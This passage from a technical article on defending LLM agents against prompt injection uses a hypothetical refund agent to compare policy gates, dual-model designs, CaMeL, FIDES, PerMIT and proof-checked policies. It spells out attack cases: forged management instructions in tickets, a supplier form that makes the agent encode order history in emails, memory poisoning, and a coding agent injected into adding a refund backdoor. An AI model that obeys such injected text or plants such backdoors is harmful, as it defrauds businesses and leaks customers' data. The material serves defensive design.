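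Tether also tracks where sensitive data has gone. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential server list over it, and uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether permits the first and blocks the second. To avoid missing such flows, it assumes that anything a program has read may be in anything the program writes afterwards. This assumption is safe but sometimes wrong. An agent that searches the whole disk for a word will open secret files, and Tether then blocks later actions even if the agent made no use of those files.

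The table gives the reported results for each approach. The tool-call figures come from *Kairos*, which measured Progent, a system whose rules a language model derives from the user's task.

| Where the check sits | Attacks | Ordinary work | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls: Progent, tested in *Kairos* | 11.5% succeeded (47.0% with no defence) | 78.2% of tasks completed (82.7% with no defence) | No figure in this comparison |
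| HTTP requests: Meng and colleagues | All 12 scripted attacks blocked | No end-to-end figure | Page navigation took 7.25 to 15% longer |
| Files and network: *Kairos* | 2.7% succeeded (47.0% with no defence) | 85.1% of tasks completed (82.7% with no defence) | About 2 ms per file operation, 1.2 ms per request, 17.7% more tokens |
| System calls and network: Sistla and colleagues | All 344 attacks in scope blocked | 4.7% of harmless runs blocked | No figure, but tracing slowed the experiments |

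These tests measure different things. Meng and colleagues came closest to the hostile-model test, because they replaced the agent with scripts that carried out the attacks directly, such as creating an access token on GitLab. The result shows that the extension enforces its rules on a fully compromised agent. But every attack needed an action the rules forbade, so the test doesn't show how much harm an attacker could do with permitted actions.

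The *Kairos* benchmark uses simulated tools, so the researchers passed tool calls to the monitor through an adapter. The monitor therefore received named tools and arguments, which are easier to judge than the raw file operations and requests it would receive in use. When the researchers made it refuse everything that the fixed rules couldn't approve, attack success stayed about the same, but the agent completed only 42.7 percent of its tasks. The rules therefore provided the measured security, and the second model mostly allowed legitimate work that the rules couldn't approve. On another benchmark, 8.8 percent of attacks succeeded when the attacker rewrote each injection over six rounds.

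Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs and counted only those in which Tether could trace every action. They left out background processes and database queries, which Tether can block but can't follow in detail. They also excluded attacks visible only in the content, such as malicious code in a file that the agent had permission to edit. They had refined their rules by running them on benchmark recordings, so false alarms may be more common on unfamiliar tasks. Auto mode, the model-based monitor in Claude Code, caught 91.6 percent of the same attacks and blocked 9.7 percent of the harmless runs. When its instructions included the policy, auto mode blocked 3.5 percent of the harmless runs, fewer than Tether did, but also caught fewer attacks, 89.2 percent.

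The same researchers had a language model try to break Tether. An early version failed in 40 percent of the tests, partly because the tracer overlooked hard links, which give one file several names. After repairs, the failure rate fell to zero. Each failure led to a specific bug that somebody could fix, which is often how checkers are made correct. But the tests covered only ten tasks in an artificial environment, so they can't show that no bugs remain.

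The refund agent doesn't need a browser or a command line, so the shop should remove both. The agent can then act only through a few clearly named tools, and a check on tool calls can cover them. This won't work for a coding agent, which has to run arbitrary programs. It needs a check at the system boundary, where the monitor can record every action but has to infer more about what each one means.

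### Policy engines and sandboxes in use

Several companies now offer parts of this design as products. AWS's AgentCore Gateway sits between an agent and its remote tools and blocks every call unless a Cedar rule permits it. A rule that forbids a call overrides any rule that permits it, whatever their order. AWS gives the example of a retailer's customer service agent that might exceed its refund limit or look up the wrong customer's data. The shop's first two invariants prohibit almost exactly these actions.

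The gateway also hides tools that the rules would always refuse, which reduces pointless attempts. AWS argues that a model can't call a tool it doesn't know about, but an attacker who knows the tool's name can put it in a ticket, so the protection comes from refusing the call. The gateway checks only the traffic that goes through it, so the shop still has to close the other routes.

Cedar evaluates each request separately, so it can't by itself catch a large refund split into small ones. InfoQ (2026) describes Dogwood, an extension of Cedar for rules about sequences, such as "get approval before acting" or "stay under a running total". A shop with only Cedar can enforce some of these rules if its own code looks up the total already refunded and includes it in each request. Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose policy engine with its own rule language, can fill the same role as Cedar.

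Sandboxes prevent programs from bypassing the checks on their actions. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* announces Rex, an open-source program that runs scripts for agents and people. The scripts are written in Rhai, a language with no built-in access to the computer. A script can read a log file or restart a service only through an operation that Rex provides, and Rex checks each one against a Cedar policy. According to Sistla and colleagues, NVIDIA's OpenShell takes the more conventional approach of combining kernel-level limits on file access with a filter on network connections. Because OpenShell checks each action separately, it would not detect that a harmless report had become confidential.

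### Three rules for the refund agent

In the new design, a customer has to log in to open a ticket. The harness starts a fresh session for each ticket and records the customer's identity outside the model's context. The gate then checks these rules in order and applies the first one that matches.

```
read_order(order)
  allow if order.customer = session.customer

refund(order, amount)
  deny  if order.customer ≠ session.customer
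  deny  if amount ≤ 0
  deny  if order.refunded + amount > order.paid
  allow if order.refunded + amount ≤ 200
  allow if an unused approval matches this order and amount

anything else
  deny
```

The model supplies only an order number and an amount. The gate looks up everything else in the shop's own records. (Email needs a separate rule, since a message to the right customer can still leak data.)

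For the first invariant, the gate adds up all refunds on an order, so splitting a large refund doesn't avoid the need for approval. A manager approves refunds on a page the agent can't reach. The page shows the order and the amount from the gate's records, because a manager who sees only the model's summary might approve something different from what the gate will pay. Each approval covers one order and one amount, and works once.

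The second invariant depends mainly on the comparison with `session.customer`. When the comparison fails, the gate should reply "order not found", since "this order belongs to someone else" reveals that the order exists. The invariant also depends on the fresh session, because a model that kept notes from earlier tickets could repeat another customer's details without making any query for the gate to refuse. Bhattarai and Vu describe this kind of leak in a research group, where an agent saves one scientist's methods in a shared memory and later includes them in an answer to a colleague.

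The fourth invariant needs no rule in the gate, because the design gives the agent no access to the key. A small payment service stores the key on a separate machine and accepts requests only from the gate. If the provider accepts signed requests, the service signs each one and the key never leaves the machine. Some providers require the key in every request. In that case, the shop has to reword the invariant to allow sending the key to the provider, or the first refund will violate it. The service also has to keep the key out of its error messages, which may end up in the model's context.

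With these changes, all three invariants pass the hostile-model test. The TCB for them no longer includes the model, but it still contains a lot of software: the gate and its rules, the login system, the order database, the approval page, the payment service, the firewall and the machines they run on.

### A refused request and a permitted one

Suppose a customer who paid €5,400 for order 5512 submits a ticket containing supposed new instructions from the shop's management to refund €5,000 immediately. The customer writes that a manager named Jansen has already approved the refund. The model treats the instructions as genuine and proposes a refund with three fields: the order, the amount and "approved by Jansen".

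The refund action has only two fields, so the gate rejects the proposal as malformed. The model tries again without the third field. The gate looks up the order and finds that it belongs to this customer and has not been refunded. The new total would be €5,000, which is above €200, and the database contains no approval for this order and amount. No line allows the request, so the gate denies it and logs the denial. If the attacker's text then leads the model to propose calling the payment provider directly, the gate finds no such action in its set. Even a script that got onto the machine would have neither a network route to the provider nor the key.

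Another customer has bought a coffee machine for €180. The machine works perfectly, but the ticket contains a paragraph written like a company notice that requires staff to refund all coffee machines without asking questions. The model proposes a €180 refund. The order belongs to the customer, the amount doesn't exceed what the customer paid, and the total is below €200, so the gate allows the refund. The customer keeps both the machine and the money.

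The gate worked correctly, and the first, second and fourth invariants held. The fifth failed because nothing in the ticket merited a refund and no rule in the gate could detect that. Bhattarai and Vu accept this limit for their own design, which is meant to stop forbidden actions, not to prevent every harm that permitted actions can cause.

The shop can at least limit the damage by capping automatic refunds at €2,000 a day. Without the cap, a hundred accounts using the same trick would take €18,000. With it, the shop would lose at most €2,000 a day until somebody looked into it. But the attacker could use up the day's allowance by noon, and honest customers with broken coffee machines would then have to wait for a human.

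## Keeping untrusted text from steering permitted actions

The command gate decides whether to allow each request based on the request's contents and the shop's records. It has no information about which text led the model to make the request or where the values in it came from. An attacker can therefore stay within the rules by getting the model to call a permitted tool with the wrong contents.

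The third invariant, that customer data goes only to the address on file, shows the problem. If the refund agent wrote only to customers, the gate could ignore any recipient the model proposed and fill in the address from the customer's record. But suppose the agent also emails suppliers about faulty goods. These emails may describe the fault, but they mustn't contain the buyer's home address or order history. A dishonest supplier, knowing that customers will paste its warranty form into their tickets, could add an instruction to the form to encode the order history in these emails. The gate would allow such an email because the supplier is a permitted recipient and the gate can't recognise the encoded order history.

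The enforcing code can refuse this email only if it can detect that part of the body came from a customer's record. That can't be determined from the text, so software outside the model has to keep track of it. Information-flow control does this with labels that record where a value came from and who may receive it. Dorothy Denning published the theory in 1976, for conventional programs. Its use in agents grew out of the simpler idea of keeping untrusted text away from the model that calls the tools.

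### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary software controller passes values between them.

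Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email.

1. The privileged model requests the email and names a variable for it, `$VAR1`. The controller fetches the email and stores it there.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller puts the email's text into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model writes a reply that contains only the name `$VAR2`. The controller fills in the summary when it displays the reply to the user.

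If the email contains an injection, only the quarantined model reads it, and the worst that model can do is write a bad summary. Willison allowed one exception to the separation, for cases where the quarantined model chooses from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and pass it on.

Willison called the solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use. The protection is lost if a single mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model, or if a user pastes an attacker's text into the request.

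*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains another flaw, which researchers at Google DeepMind found later. For example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, but if an attacker has added text to the notes, it may return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then passes the variable containing that address to the email tool, and the attacker receives the document without having changed the plan.

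### Six patterns for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they rely on current language models. They recommend building agents that can do less, so that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input cannot trigger an action with harmful side effects. They describe six patterns that work towards this, one of which is Willison's.

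| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker's text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads their results | Lead the model to pick the wrong item, if the text is in the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes the list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data | Change the contents of a call, such as the body of an email |
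| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns, say, yes or no | Change the answer about its own document |
| Two models | The privileged model handles untrusted values only by name | Change the value behind a name |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a whole program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Change the contents of a call |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request from the context before the model replies | Influence the steps that come before the removal |

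For a customer service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action selector and context minimisation. The shop could build a simple version of the refund agent this way, with a model that only chooses between showing an order's status, explaining the returns policy and opening a refund request for a clerk. No ticket could then make it write to a supplier, but it couldn't answer a question nobody had foreseen.

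The more flexible patterns leave the contents of permitted calls open to attack. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an assistant has to email today's schedule to the user's boss. With a fixed plan, an injection in the calendar can't add a recipient, but it can rewrite the message.

### Labels and a check before every call

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that gives every piece of data two labels. The integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists the people who may read it.

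A value that derives from several others gets a combination of their labels, which Costa and colleagues write with the symbol ⊔:

trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

{Anna, Ben, Carla} ⊔ {Ben, Carla, Dirk} = {Ben, Carla}

FIDES treats a model's output as derived from everything in its context, because nobody can tell which parts influenced it. If any part of the context is untrusted, the output is untrusted too, and only people who may read every part may read the output.

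Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules. The first permits a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, only if the decision to take it and all its arguments are trusted. The second permits a message only if every recipient may read everything in it. The second rule limits where data can go but doesn't prevent injections, because an attacker's text can still cause a message to be sent. An operator can relax the first rule for particular arguments, for example to allow an untrusted summary in a message when the decision to send it is trusted.

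In a simple agent, one untrusted email makes the model's whole context untrusted, and these rules then block every consequential action. FIDES therefore uses Willison's variables, but only for data that would change the label of the context. The planner, the model that chooses the tool calls, can still work with trusted data directly. It can also read the contents of a variable, but doing so makes its context untrusted.

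The planner can also get information from untrusted text by having a quarantined model answer a question about it in a fixed form, such as yes or no. FIDES records that form in the answer's label, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email. The answer carries only one bit, which is too little to contain an instruction, although an attacker can still control whether it is yes or no.

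Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of tracking can enforce explicit secrecy, which means that secret data never flows directly to a place where the attacker can read it. The attacker may still learn something from which tools the agent calls. If the refund agent emailed a supplier only when the buyer had complained before, the email's arrival would reveal the earlier complaint, whatever the email contained. Preventing this would essentially mean forbidding every publicly visible call once the agent had read anything secret.

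### The third invariant in CaMeL

CaMeL, the DeepMind system that Willison describes, fixes the plan more firmly. A privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of Python before any untrusted data arrives. A quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted data. A custom interpreter runs the program, records which values each new value derives from, and checks a policy before each tool call.

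CaMeL assumes that the person making the request is honest. The refund agent can't rely on that if the request is the customer's ticket, so the shop has to supply its own request, such as "Read the ticket, find the order it concerns and email the customer an answer", and have the ticket treated as data. The privileged model could turn this request into the following program.

```
ticket  = read_ticket()
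number  = quarantined_llm("Which order is this about?", ticket, output=int)
order   = read_order(number)
reply   = quarantined_llm("Answer the customer's question", [ticket, order])
address = address_on_file()
send_email(recipient=address, body=reply)
```

The function `address_on_file` takes no argument from the program. It gets the customer's identity from the login session and the address from the shop's records. The interpreter labels each value as the program runs.

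| Value | Where it came from | Trusted | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ticket` | The customer, and anyone whose text the customer pasted in | No | This customer |
| `number` | `ticket` | No | This customer |
| `order` | The order database, selected by `number` | No | This customer |
| `reply` | `ticket` and `order` | No | This customer |
| `address` | The shop's customer records | Yes | This customer |

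The order record is accurate, but it gets an untrusted label because it was looked up using an untrusted number. The shop's policy allows `send_email` if the recipient is trusted and is permitted to receive the body. Both conditions hold here, so the email goes out.

Suppose the ticket contains a pasted instruction to send a copy of everything to another address. The first quarantined call can return only a number. A wrong number would select another order, but the gate still refuses orders that belong to other customers. The second call can write anything into the reply, but the reply's text can't change where the email is sent. If the privileged model had written a program that takes the address from the ticket, as in Bob's case, the address would be untrusted and the interpreter would stop the email.

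The second condition blocks the dishonest supplier's attack. An email containing an encoded order history derives from `order`, and the supplier isn't allowed to receive that data. The interpreter tracks the value through the program, so it doesn't have to recognise the history in the text.

Two gaps remain, and the shop has to close them with ordinary code. An invisible image in the reply could still leak the order history, and labels don't prevent this because the email does go to the customer. The shop should send replies as plain text and remove web addresses. It also has to protect the customer's email address on file. If someone who has stolen a customer's password can change that address and open a ticket a minute later, the agent will send them the data without violating the invariant.

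### Results on AgentDojo and newer tests

The AgentDojo benchmark simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. Costa and colleagues used its 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals to test agents built on GPT-4o. The basic agent in the table below is a plain loop without hidden variables. The last column gives the average over the four environments when nobody attacks.

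| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 152 | 84% |
| FIDES variables, no checks | 21 | 61% |
| Basic, with label checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES, with label checks | 0 | 50% |

The label checks stopped the attacks in both agents, and the hidden variables recovered some of the tasks lost to the checks. With o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, FIDES completed 16 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent with the same checks.

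AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks. The zeros come from Costa and colleagues, who reviewed such cases by hand and excluded actions that the policy permits and attacks that only alter text without redirecting the agent or leaking data. They also chose the labels knowing the benchmark's attacks, and marked as untrusted every field that at least one attack used. The shop doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. If it labels a field as trusted and an attacker finds a way to write to it, the checks will approve whatever follows.

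The loss of completed work looks smaller in a later study. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier tests compared a protected agent working alone with an unprotected agent that could take any action. Real products such as GitHub Copilot ask a person to approve consequential actions. They therefore counted how many AgentDojo tasks each agent could complete without asking for approval. The basic agent had to ask before every consequential action, while the others had to ask only when a label check failed. They also built a new planner, PRUDENTIA, on top of FIDES. These are the results with o3-mini.

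| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval | Approvals needed over all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Basic, with label checks | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | about 17 |

PRUDENTIA improves on FIDES mostly by telling the planner about the labels and the policy, so that it can look for a plan that complies. Before the planner opens a variable, it has to explain why it needs to and say which calls it will make afterwards. PRUDENTIA changes the prompts and tools but not the enforcement code.

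Kolluri and colleagues also ran PRUDENTIA on WASP, a benchmark in which an agent uses copies of GitLab and Reddit. Attackers diverted the basic agent in 14.6 to 61.1 percent of cases, depending on the model and site. They never diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals, took about as many steps as the basic agent and completed at least as many tasks. But WASP has only two ordinary tasks, writing a comment and upvoting a post, and neither requires the agent to understand the untrusted text.

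Results are much worse when the next step depends on what the agent finds. *AgentDyn*, a 2026 benchmark of such tasks, found that CaMeL completed none of them in the configurations tested, according to *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026). This is roughly what one would expect, since CaMeL writes its program before reading anything the agent finds.

### What relative security proves

Some researchers have turned from benchmarks to proofs, which first require a definition of success. The traditional definition is too strict because it requires that nothing an outsider receives ever depends on the user's private data. That would rule out an assistant whose job is to answer meeting requests with the user's free hours.

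Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, instead compares the agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. A leak is a pair of runs with the same attacker input but different secrets that the attacker can tell apart. The real agent is relatively secure if, for each of its leaks, the reference agent also has a leak between the same secrets, possibly with a different attacker input.

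In one of Dongol's examples, an email tricks the meeting assistant into sending the user's calendar. The attacker could have obtained the calendar with a genuine meeting request, so this doesn't count as a leak added by the injection. If the email also gets the assistant to send a password reset code, that leak counts, because no request would make the reference agent send the code.

Dongol's main theorem is that any plan run behind a fence is relatively secure. A fence is a monitor that permanently removes every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent reads untrusted text. The fence's position is critical because if the agent reads an email and then a secret before losing its email tool, an injection can use that tool to send the secret.

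Dongol used Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical argument, to check the proofs and verdicts on 25 small example agents. The theorem requires that each injection cause at most one tool call and that the model obey injections on a schedule that doesn't depend on the secrets. The hostile-model test is stricter, because the attacker's program could wait to act until it had read something interesting. The attacker in the theorem also sees the contents and order of messages but not their timing.

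The theorem also relies on seven assumptions about the deployment, including that every tool call and read goes through the monitor, that the attacker can't see refusals, that a new session clears everything the model retained from untrusted text, and that attackers can't write to sources the system treats as trusted. A trusted calendar that accepts invitations from strangers violates the last assumption.

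The definition can allow an injection to reveal more than the reference agent would. Suppose the plan lets a customer guess a secret number and replies "right" or "wrong". For any two numbers, some guess tells them apart. An injection that makes the agent send the whole number therefore doesn't count as a new leak, even though a single reply from the reference agent reveals only one bit. Dongol gives a stronger version that rejects this case. A monitor that refuses every call also counts as relatively secure, so a designer has to check separately that the agent can still do its job.

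A fence would remove the refund agent's email tool once it read the ticket, so the agent could never reply. The agent needs labels, which can permit an email to the customer even after it has read the ticket.

### What PerMIT proves

Jiang and colleagues study agents that keep notes from one session to the next. An injection saved in those notes can take effect months later, when no one would still connect it with the web page it came from. PerMIT keeps untrusted notes from the planner much as CaMeL does with untrusted data. The planner receives a handle, which is a name without contents, and a quarantined model searches the notes. Text from the notes reaches the planner only after someone confirms it at a gate that displays the exact text, its source and the user's original instruction.

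The first theorem, Action Integrity, covers the arguments of sensitive tools. Each one is either something the user typed exactly or something the user confirmed, character for character, for that tool. The second, Reasoning Integrity, covers the planner's behaviour. Take two runs in which the user types the same things, the random choices are the same and only the untrusted notes differ. If the gate displays the same things and receives the same decisions in both, the planner does exactly the same in both:

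DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂)

Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the two runs, DT is the complete record of what the gate displayed and what the user decided, and Beh is everything the planner did. Hidden text can therefore influence the planner only through something that appeared on the screen.

Jiang and colleagues checked the core of both proofs in Lean 4, another program for verifying mathematics. The theorems assume that the system correctly labels data by source, that nobody alters stored notes and that the gate displays them faithfully. Under the theorems, anything the user confirms counts as authorized, even a thief's address.

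Even without such a mistake, Action Integrity isn't enough for the third invariant, because a clerk's confirmation approves each value for a tool separately, not the combination of values in a call. Suppose a clerk confirms an email with Anna's order history to Anna's address, and later an email with Ben's history to Ben's address. If the agent keeps both in its memory, the theorem permits it to send Anna's history to Ben, because the clerk has confirmed both the history and the address for the email tool. The shop would still need a rule that checks whether the recipient may read the body.

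On Trojan Hippo, a benchmark of attacks through memory, attacks on undefended agents succeeded up to 80 percent of the time. PerMIT with a gate that accepted everything reduced this to 0 to 10 percent, depending on the model. When a language model made the gate's decisions, no attack succeeded. The agents then averaged 71 to 93 percent on ordinary memory tasks, compared with 89 to 97 percent with a gate that always decided correctly. But this puts the language model inside the TCB, and Jiang and colleagues leave open how well it would resist an attacker who searches for text that makes it decide wrongly.

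### Whether the planner is still in the base

In these designs the planner reads the attacker's raw text only if it opens a variable or someone confirms the text. Most of the designers don't claim that this takes the planning model out of the trusted computing base. Costa and colleagues list the language models among the trusted components, Kolluri and colleagues list the planner, and Dongol assumes a trusted planner and leaves its correctness out of scope.

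Dongol's definition shows what that assumption covers, because the real agent and the reference agent run the same plan. If the planner wrote a program that emailed every order to a stranger, both agents would send the emails, and the real agent would still count as relatively secure.

PerMIT's theorems assume less about the planner. They hold for any strategy it might follow, so they guarantee its isolation from the attacker's text even if the planner is hostile. A hostile planner still can't pass a sensitive tool a value that the user neither typed nor confirmed, but it can choose badly among the values it has.

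Whether the refund agent's planner is inside the base for the third invariant depends on how the shop writes its email rule. Suppose an attacker controls the planner and writes a thief's address into the program. Because the planner has so far read only the shop's own request, its output is labeled "trusted". A rule that requires only a trusted recipient would let the email through. So would the rule Kolluri and colleagues use for outgoing data, which permits a message if the decision to send it was trusted *or* the recipients are allowed to read the contents. They chose it so that a user can deliberately share private information. Under either rule, the planner is inside the base.

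The shop's rule allows an email only if its recipient is permitted to receive the body, with no exceptions. The thief isn't on the list for any order, so the interpreter blocks the email whatever the program contains. Both models are outside the trusted computing base for this invariant, provided that the tools set the labels and neither model can change them. The base still includes the interpreter, the labelling code in each tool, the policy and the customer records.

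This difference matters because an attacker can sometimes influence the planner without sending it any text. A backdoor triggered by the date, like the one in *SilentCall*, would work even in a planner that had read only the shop's request.

Rules about labels don't ensure that the planner does what the shop asked. It can look up the wrong one of a customer's orders, or write a program that never sends a reply. In one AgentDojo test, the planner had to change the user's password if there was a suspicious transaction. It classified a transaction as suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password without reading what the payment was for. Costa and colleagues note that this broke no policy, because the planner had used only trusted data. Both the planner and the quarantined model are therefore inside the trusted computing base for a promise that every customer gets an answer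 to their question.

### Costs and possible remedies

Task completion suffers most when the agent has to read something before it can know what to do. Costa and colleagues put about 43 percent of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks in this group, but only 5 percent of the office tasks and 10 percent of the travel tasks. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also what an attacker using prompt injection wants it to do. FIDES blocks most of these tasks by design.

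Some tasks that depend on untrusted text can still be completed. A planner that needs to know whether an email contains a meeting request can ask the quarantined model for a yes or no, then have it fill in the date and time. PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse untrusted data, which changes its label to trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, endorsing the email once replaces ten separate approvals, but the user then has to notice anything malicious in the whole email before any job starts.

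Limiting the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer doesn't solve the problem for refunds. Suppose the program asks the model whether the ticket merits a refund and acts on the answer. The customer with the working coffee machine would still get €180, because the ticket can change the answer from "no" to "yes" even if it can't give the planner instructions.

Labels also tend to spread. With the basic agent, checks cut the share of completed Slack tasks from 93 to 20 percent, because a single untrusted message restricted everything after it. Hidden variables help, though the planner sometimes confuses their names or opens one unnecessarily. Costa and colleagues also point to a method that identifies the inputs that influenced a model's answer and regenerates it from those alone, so that it carries fewer restrictions.

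Eventually, someone has to write rules for releasing data. In the refund agent, the ticket may go only to the customer, so even an honest description of a fault can't reach the supplier. The shop could let the quarantined model choose one of 20 fault codes and allow that code to go to the supplier. The choice carries at most 4.3 bits. If the rule accepts only codes derived from the ticket alone, none of those bits can come from the order record. The shop would also have to reword the third invariant, since a fault code from a ticket is still customer data.

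Such rules are easy to get wrong. Kolluri and colleagues deliberately gave PRUDENTIA no general way to make private data public, because whether doing so is appropriate depends so much on the situation. The DeepMind researchers list the need to write and maintain policies as a weakness of CaMeL. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he still hasn't fully figured out Amazon's system for access permissions, and he is nervous about any design that expects ordinary users to think about permissions. This objection is strongest for a personal assistant, whose owner may ask for anything, and weaker for the shop, which knows its rules in advance.

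These designs have had little visible effect on the best-known products so far. Kolluri and colleagues list OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's computer-use agent and GitHub Copilot as systems that still rely on human confirmation, with imperfect rules for when to ask. Developers could add labels to such a product and keep the confirmations. In the o3-mini tests, label checks alone removed about a third of the confirmations, and the basic agent completed just as many tasks.

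## Using code and policies that a model wrote

In the improved design, a gate, an interpreter and a set of label rules uphold the shop's first four invariants, and the model is outside the trusted computing base for them. But a language model may well write that code.

Suppose the developer asks a coding agent to write the gate, and the agent reads a web page containing a prompt injection while it works. The agent writes the gate the shop wanted but adds a line that allows any refund on order 7731904. No model makes refund decisions at run time, so a reviewer who looks only at run-time outputs would conclude that the design passes the hostile-model test, even though the attacker still gets the money. The test therefore has to include everything a model wrote for the system beforehand, such as the gate's code, access rules, firewall settings and tool labels.

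The gate's code is part of the trusted computing base no matter who wrote it. Whether the model that wrote it is also part of the base depends on why the shop accepted the code. If the shop accepted it only because the model usually writes good code, the €200 limit again depends on the model's weights. But unlike tool calls, the code stays the same from one ticket to the next, so the shop can spend a week examining it before the first refund.

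Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the lines of code that the company merged into production, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This is one AI developer's count of its own code, and it doesn't show how much of that code enforces security rules. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and human review has become a bottleneck.

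Anthropic now also has Claude review every proposed change. In a retrospective analysis, such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The reviews are useful, but in the hostile-model test the attacker would write both the code and the review.

### Proof-carrying code

Lampson and colleagues kept large, unreliable searches out of the trusted computing base by checking only the answer. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) did the same for programs from an untrusted source. Their examples included packet filters, small programs that pick out the network packets an application wants. Packet filters run fastest inside the operating system's kernel, where a stray memory access can do serious damage.

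The kernel could accept only filters signed by someone its developers trust. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, considers this weak, because trusted people can make errors or even act maliciously, and the compilers they write can be faulty or malicious too. The alternative is for the program to come with a proof.

1. **Safety policy.** The kernel's developers publish the operations a program may perform and the condition for each, for example that it may read only certain addresses. The policy also covers what the program can assume when it starts and what it must guarantee when it returns.
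2. **Program.** The producer writes the filter in machine code, with any optimizations, and supplies a statement for each loop that holds on every pass.
3. **Proof.** A simple procedure works backwards through the code and builds a logical formula called the verification condition. Each instruction that reads memory adds a requirement that the address be readable at that point. If the formula is provable, every run obeys the policy. The producer finds a proof by any available method and attaches it.
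4. **Checker.** The kernel computes the formula again from the code it received and checks that the attached proof proves this formula. If it does, the kernel can run the filter as often as it likes without further checks.

The kernel must compute the formula itself, because a dishonest producer could otherwise attach a valid proof about a different program. If someone changes the code or the proof in transit, the check usually fails. If the check succeeds, the changed program still satisfies the policy, so the scheme needs no signature.

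Finding a proof can take a long search or human help, but checking one only requires confirming that each step follows a listed rule. Necula estimates that a naive version of the rules for his checker fits in a couple of pages of code. His hand-written filters ran ten times faster than equivalent ones in a standard system that interprets each filter and checks its memory accesses as it runs.

The proof covers only what the policy mentions. Necula's main example is a function that adds up the numbers in a list. The policy requires it to read only valid memory and, if it finishes, to return an integer. A function that always returned zero would pass, and so would one that never finished.

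### Certificates for language-model pipelines

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) applies this structure to the software around a language model. The model proposes an action in a fixed format, and a small runtime allows the action only if its conditions hold. The proofs are written in Lean, a programming language whose small kernel checks them.

The kernel's acceptance is not enough to make a certificate valid, because Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that an author can write where a proof is missing. A model could use it to "prove" anything. Koomullil therefore also has Lean list everything the proof assumes, which may include only three standard axioms and the assumptions that the designer declared.

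Some of those assumptions concern language. Lean can verify that a set of claims has 82.3 percent support according to given scores, but it can't verify that the scores are right. Koomullil names five such dependencies, including judgements about whether two sentences mean the same thing and whether a passage supports a claim. A model that makes these judgements is inside the trusted computing base, as a critic model is.

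Koomullil also tested the action certificates in a controlled file system. They blocked 67 percent of the unsafe actions he injected, which was below his target of 95 percent but above the 28 percent blocked by a list of forbidden patterns. They blocked no legitimate deletions or similar actions. The proofs were valid, but attacks got through because the conditions were incomplete, and the log showed which clauses were missing.

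Sistla and colleagues used the same approach to write the policy for Tether, whose policy engine they built in Lean. A language model drafted the rules, and the researchers tried each draft on recorded runs. Lean checked that seven invariants still held, including that secret data never enters the agent's context. The final policy has 24 rules, and the proofs cover runs of any length. A language model also wrote the proofs, which is safe because Lean's kernel rejects invalid proofs.

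### A model drafts the refund rule

For a rule as simple as the €200 limit, the shop can use a solver, such as Z3, instead of writing a proof. A solver takes a formula and either finds values that make it true or shows that none exist. The developer writes a formula that describes a violation, so any values the solver finds are a way to break the rule.

Let *a* be the amount of the requested refund, *r* the total already refunded on the order, and *m* the statement that a manager has approved this refund. The model's first draft allows a refund if a ≤ 200 or m. The developer specifies the invariant as the shop first wrote it, "No refund above €200 without human approval", and the solver looks for a violation:

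(a ≤ 200 ∨ m) ∧ a > 200 ∧ ¬m

The symbols mean "or", "and" and "not". There is no solution, because without an approval the draft requires a ≤ 200, which contradicts a > 200. The draft therefore meets the specification, but the agent can still refund €600 on one order by issuing three refunds of €200.

A better solver wouldn't find this problem, because the formula doesn't mention *r*. The developer has to add to the specification that no refund may take an order's total above €200 without approval:

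(a ≤ 200 ∨ m) ∧ r + a > 200 ∧ ¬m

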